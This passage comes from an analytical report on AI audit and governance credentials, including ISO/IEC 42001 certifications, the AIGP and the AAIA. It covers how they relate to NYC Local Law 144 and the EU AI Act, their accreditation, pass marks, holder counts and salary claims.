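BABL AI, an American company that audits algorithms, carries out bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), its researchers set out an approach to such audits that, like ForHumanity's, borrows from financial audit.

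For a tool that selects candidates, the city requires the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The auditor does this for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

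An auditor can easily check the arithmetic, but it is harder to judge whether the data are complete, whether the groups are large enough to give meaningful results, and whether the employer uses the tool as the vendor claims. ForHumanity's New York course could help with that work, but the law does not require an FHCA. A BABL AI audit only has to satisfy the city's rules on independence and calculation.

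### Who may assess conformity under the EU AI Act

ForHumanity says that holders of its EU AI Act credential will be well equipped to carry out third-party audits against its criteria, which is plausible. It also calls conformity with those criteria "the highest form of comprehensive compliance with the Act available", but that claim has no basis in the Act.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control and does not need an outside auditor. Providers of biometric systems can also do this if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards or the European Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. AI covered by existing product safety law, such as the law on medical devices,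 follows the assessment procedure in that law, which often involves a notified body.

The provider always signs the EU declaration of conformity. An FHCA holder could help a provider with internal control or work for a notified body, but the credential does not give its holder a notified body's powers.

ForHumanity's criteria don't have special legal status either. Under the Act, a provider can normally rely on a presumption of conformity if it follows harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, or the Commission's common specifications, to the extent that they cover the requirements. ForHumanity says it developed its criteria through its work with the European committee writing AI standards, and will submit them to "the EU AIDB" for approval. It apparently means the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and member states and has no power under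 the Act to approve private audit criteria. A provider might still reasonably pay for a ForHumanity audit because it could find problems that the provider missed.

The Digital Services Act creates more work for independent auditors because it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an audit every year. The Act's conditions on independence and expertise apply to the auditing organisation. A person with ForHumanity's credential for the Act could join that organisation's team, but hiring them would not make an otherwise ineligible firm eligible.

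## How rigorous, widely held and recognised are the credentials?

PECB's ISO/IEC 42001 lead implementer and lead auditor certifications gained accreditation in August 2026. The AIGP and the AAIA do not appear on their issuers' lists of accredited certifications. Accreditation is a check on how an issuer runs an exam. Employers have much less evidence on whether people who pass do better work, and the available figures on holders and salaries add little.

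### Which exams have accreditation

An accreditation schedule lists each certification the accreditor has checked. UKAS is the UK's national accreditation body. Its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for PECB, dated 3 November, lists six credentials, including the two for ISO/IEC 42001. According to PECB (2026), the AI credentials joined the schedule on 18 August. The schedule names only the lead grades, so provisional auditors should ask PECB before they describe their certificates as accredited.

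PECB's other accreditations have different scopes. The IAS accreditation (2024) covered information security, environmental management, anti-bribery and several other fields, but not ISO/IEC 42001, which had been published only weeks earlier. It ran until January 2026, so anyone relying on IAS would need to check the current scope. In France, Cofrac's *Attestation d'accréditation* (2025) covers PECB only for certifying data protection officers. Yet the digital badge that PECB gives its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors cites IAS, UKAS and Cofrac together. The badge is accurate about PECB as an organisation, but a reader could easily conclude that all three bodies had checked the AI exam.

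TRECCERT, another international certifier, announced in 2026 that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US accreditor, had accredited its own ISO/IEC 42001 lead implementer and lead auditor certifications. PECB and TRECCERT each advertise a world first, but the claims can both be true because PECB means the first accredited by UKAS and TRECCERT the first accredited by ANAB. Being first doesn't make either certifier's exams better than the other's.

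Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 can also refer to the certification of organisations. BSI (2026), a British certification body, announced in March that it held accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA, which allows it to issue accredited certificates to organisations for their AI management systems. This accreditation does not extend to people who pass a BSI course.

IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four credentials, all privacy certifications, and the AIGP is not among them. However, IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2024) mentions the impartiality "upon which our reputation and accreditation rely", which a candidate could take to mean that the AIGP is accredited. IAPP has explained that its Canadian and Asian privacy credentials are too small to have the test data that accreditation requires. The AIGP may also have lacked data when it was new, but that is a guess.

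ISACA's 2025 guide for AAIA candidates lists four of its certifications as accredited: the CISA, the CISM, the CRISC (IT risk) and the CGEIT (IT governance). The AAIA is not on the list, and the guide predates the AAIR.

Accreditation is worth having, but it doesn't measure how difficult an exam is. Leanie Du Toit of UKAS says PECB's accreditation gives assurance that it operates the schemes "competently, consistently and impartially". UKAS accredited PECB's lead auditor certification although only eight of the 80 exam questions are about the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, so an employer who wants deep knowledge of the standard still has to test for it. PECB can defend that balance of questions because it had a panel analyse the job and propose the exam's domains from survey results and the skills the work requires.

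### Pass marks and pass rates

PECB's pass mark is always 70%. That is easy to understand, but fair only if every version of the exam is equally hard. IAPP and ISACA convert the number of correct answers to a scale to compare scores from different versions. For the AAIA, ISACA's scale runs from 200 to 800 and candidates need 450. Although 450 is about 42% of the way up the scale, the percentage of correct answers needed to pass may be different.

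A common way to set a pass mark is the Angoff method, in which experts estimate, for each question, what share of barely competent candidates would answer it correctly. The sum of those estimates gives a provisional pass mark. For the AIGP, a certification advisory board approves the level of competence that the exam development board requires. ISACA describes a score of 450 as "the minimum standard of knowledge". Neither IAPP's handbook nor ISACA's guide gives the method the experts used or how far they disagreed, so outsiders can't judge whether the pass marks are set at the right level.

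A single pass mark can also hide large gaps in knowledge. PECB's lead auditor exam has 60 questions on auditing and 20 on AI and the standard, and candidates need 56 correct answers to pass. In principle, someone could pass with all 20 of the AI and standard questions wrong. This is very unlikely, but an experienced auditor with a poor grasp of AI could plausibly pass. ISACA also ignores domain scores when it decides who passes the AAIA, so a candidate can do badly on the auditing questions and still pass. That matters less than it would for PECB, since AAIA holders have already passed another audit or accounting exam.

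Neither the AIGP handbook nor the AAIA guide gives a pass rate. According to AIGP Test's *AIGP Pass Rate 2026*, IAPP does not publish pass rates for any of its exams. AIGP Test, which sells exam preparation, has looked for clues to the pass rate in forums and LinkedIn posts, but people who pass are more likely to post than people who fail.

Even an official pass rate would be hard to interpret. AAIA candidates have already passed a professional exam, so many of them could pass a difficult test. Anyone can take the AIGP, so a low rate might only mean that many people took it without studying. Retakes also make the share of candidates who eventually pass higher than the share who pass first time. ISACA allows four attempts in 12 months, with a wait of 30 days after the first and 90 days after each of the next two.

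### When the examiner also sells the course

IAPP, ISACA and PECB all earn money from preparing people for their own exams. IAPP had separate groups of experts write the AIGP exam and the training, which makes it harder for a course to reveal what is on the exam. ISACA, by contrast, advertises that its study materials are "developed by the same experts who design the exams".

That may well make ISACA's materials more useful to candidates, but it also means that a high score could partly reflect whether the candidate bought them. An employer wants the exam to measure knowledge of AI auditing, and knowing how a particular group of experts writes questions doesn't help in an audit. IAPP's arrangement is better on this point.

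Using separate experts doesn't remove the issuer's commercial interest in selling training, though. In its study guide, IAPP recommends its own classes and a 100-question practice exam, written by experts it chose to match the real one. PECB sells courses through more than 2,600 partners and 2,100 trainers, who all benefit if candidates believe they need a course. This is a reason to want separate pass rates for people who did and did not take the issuer's course, which would show how large an advantage the course gives. It doesn't show that the exams are too easy.

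### Can a multiple-choice exam show audit skill?

The skills PECB requires of a lead auditor include running an opening meeting, gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively, and drafting audit conclusions. A multiple-choice exam can't test these directly. A candidate may recognise the best of several conclusions without being able to write one, and their answers won't show how they would handle an engineer who keeps postponing an interview.

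ISACA says it writes its questions to measure practical knowledge and the application of general concepts. Candidates often have to choose the best of four answers, which can take judgement when more than one is defensible. According to IAPP's 2024 handbook, about 30% of AIGP questions are linked to case studies. PECB classes some of its questions as tests of evaluation and requires audit experience for the lead grade.

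The format also has strengths. Ninety short questions cover far more of a field than three essays could, and the marks don't depend on who is marking. Questions can test whether an auditor knows what evidence to request or when a sample is too small. People who don't know these things are likely to do poor audits. A fail is therefore more informative than a pass, since a candidate who passes may know what a good audit looks like and still be unable to carry one out.

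PECB's experience requirement therefore addresses this concern better than the labels on its exam questions do, although 300 hours of poor auditing would still meet it. The mock assessment in IEEE's master class is closer to the real task, but it is still practice.

The multiple-choice format also makes cheating easier, since an accomplice only has to pass on a letter. Candidates can take both the AIGP and the AAIA at home under remote supervision. ISACA makes them scan the room with a webcam and then hold up a mirror or phone to show the screen, its edges and the keyboard. Using a phone or notes during the test voids the result. These checks make cheating harder, but an employer can more easily check what a candidate knows by asking a few questions at interview.

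Employers would most like to know whether holders audit or govern AI better than similar people without the credential. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same audit file with known faults and having reviewers who do not know who is certified count the faults each person found. The AIGP handbook, the AAIA guide and PECB's certification scheme contain no results of this kind. They support the more modest claim that the exams cover topics relevant to the job. Following holders through their careers will take time, as even the AIGP exam has existed for less than three years.

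### How many people hold them

IAPP's headline figures do not show how many people hold the AIGP. IAPP reports awarding 100,000 certifications across all its credentials, and many people have several. White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that Tobey already had four other IAPP privacy certifications.

A count of awards also includes people who have since retired or let their certification lapse, so it can be much larger than the number of current holders. More than 100,000 people had earned ISACA's security management credential by 2025, according to ISACA's *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals*, but ISACA now puts the number who hold it at just over 48,000.

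Sign-ups are an even weaker guide to how many people hold the credential. The vendor Glacis mentions over 4,000 sign-ups for the AIGP in its first month, about the same number IAPP gave for training before the exam opened. Some of those people may have failed the exam or never taken it, and the figure leaves out everyone who has signed up since.

ISACA's overview page gives holder numbers for its older certifications, but not for the AAIA, AAISM or AAIR. More than 151,000 people hold the CISA, one of nine credentials that can lead to the AAIA. The number of potential candidates is therefore higher than that, but only a small fraction of them may have passed the exam.

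For PECB, a useful count would separate provisional auditors from lead auditors, because provisional auditors may never have done an audit. A count of FHCA holders would need to separate them by law, because people qualified on India's data protection law would be little help to a company that needs an auditor for the EU AI Act.

Employers can verify an applicant's credential through a link the applicant shares. IAPP issues AIGP certificates through the digital credential service Accredible, and ISACA issues badges through Credly.

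### Do AIGP holders earn more?

AIGP holders earn 26% more than people with no certifications, according to the infographic for IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025). The underlying survey ran for six weeks in March and April 2025. More than 1,600 people from over 60 countries answered its 27 questions, according to the report (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025).

IAPP surveyed its own community rather than a random sample of people who work in AI governance, and at least 77% of respondents held one of its certifications. At most about 370 of the 1,600 respondents had none, and they were spread over many countries and levels of seniority. The infographic doesn't show the number of AIGP holders or whether the 26% is a difference between averages or medians.

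Regional pay differences alone could produce a sizeable pay gap between certified and uncertified people. Median base pay was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. Suppose certification had no effect on pay and everyone earned their region's median. If 60% of certified people were in North America and the rest in Europe, their average pay would be $158,800. If the proportions were reversed for uncertified people, their average would be $143,200. The certified group would earn 11% more solely because of where its members lived.

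Pay also depends on the job itself. Respondents who worked in both privacy and AI governance had a median salary of $169,700, 38% more than the $123,000 median for those who worked only in privacy. Privacy staff who take on AI work are obvious candidates for the AIGP, and they may have received the new duties and the pay rise before they took the exam. Senior staff also earn more whatever certificates they have, and may find it easier to get an employer to pay the exam fee.

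The comparison also doesn't separate the AIGP from other certifications. Some 39% of respondents held more than one IAPP credential, so many AIGP holders probably had a privacy certification as well. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor, cites a 2023 IAPP survey, conducted before the AIGP exam existed, that found a salary gap of 13% for people with one certification and over 27% for people with several. The 26% gap for AIGP holders could therefore be largely the one that already existed for people with several privacy certifications. Tech Jack Solutions also writes that a certification "can boost your salary", which a survey of this kind can't establish.

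Kanthasamy and Jones caution that the results are not necessarily meant to prove cause and effect, but they still call it reasonable to conclude that employees with additional qualifications tend to be more valuable to their organisations. The survey does not support that conclusion, because it measured pay and not the quality of anyone's work. A better study would track the same people's pay before and after the exam, and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not take the exam.

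ISACA's salary figures are no more useful for this purpose. ISACA advertises average pay of more than $149,000 for CISA holders without a comparison group, and gives no figure for its AI credentials.

According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), companies tend to start an AI governance programme with existing staff and then hire managers. In its case studies, many companies with newer programmes chose managers with experience in a related field such as privacy. For employers like these, the AIGP is probably useful in addition to relevant experience, but a poor substitute for it.

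### Recognition by governments and regulators

The *Information Security* entry on My Next Move, a US government site for exploring careers, describes one issuer's ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certification and how often holders must renew it. A listing there does not oblige anyone to obtain the certificate.

Approval for particular jobs carries more weight. The US Department of Defense has approved the CISM under Manual 8140.03, its rules on qualifications for cyber staff. That approval does not necessarily extend to the AAISM when a security manager adds it to the CISM.

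Data protection officers in France can earn a certificate with much stronger recognition than the AI credentials have. In 2018 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, adopted its own criteria for certifying these officers, along with requirements for the bodies that certify them. Certifiers such as PECB need accreditation from Cofrac to take part. The certificate is voluntary, but employers know that the regulator decided what a holder must be able to do. An AI regulator could set criteria for AI governance credentials in the same way.

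International accreditation agreements are a weaker form of recognition. TRECCERT says its certifications have "uninterrupted global recognition" because ANAB belongs to Global Accreditation Cooperation, a body formed in January 2026 from two older associations of accreditors. Members accept each other's accreditations, so a certifier doesn't need to seek approval country by country, but regulators and employers don't have to accept certificate holders.

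Training companies can also use the EU AI Act's provision on AI literacy to sell their courses. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI, given what the staff already knew and how they would use the systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy, so companies should check the current wording before they buy training to comply with it.

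Under the 2024 wording, the duty fell on the organisation and covered everyone who operated AI on its behalf. An employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants could reasonably send its governance lead on an AIGP course, but it would also have to make sure that the recruiters who use the tool every day understood when to distrust the ranking. A short session on that tool would probably teach them more than 30 hours of AIGP study.
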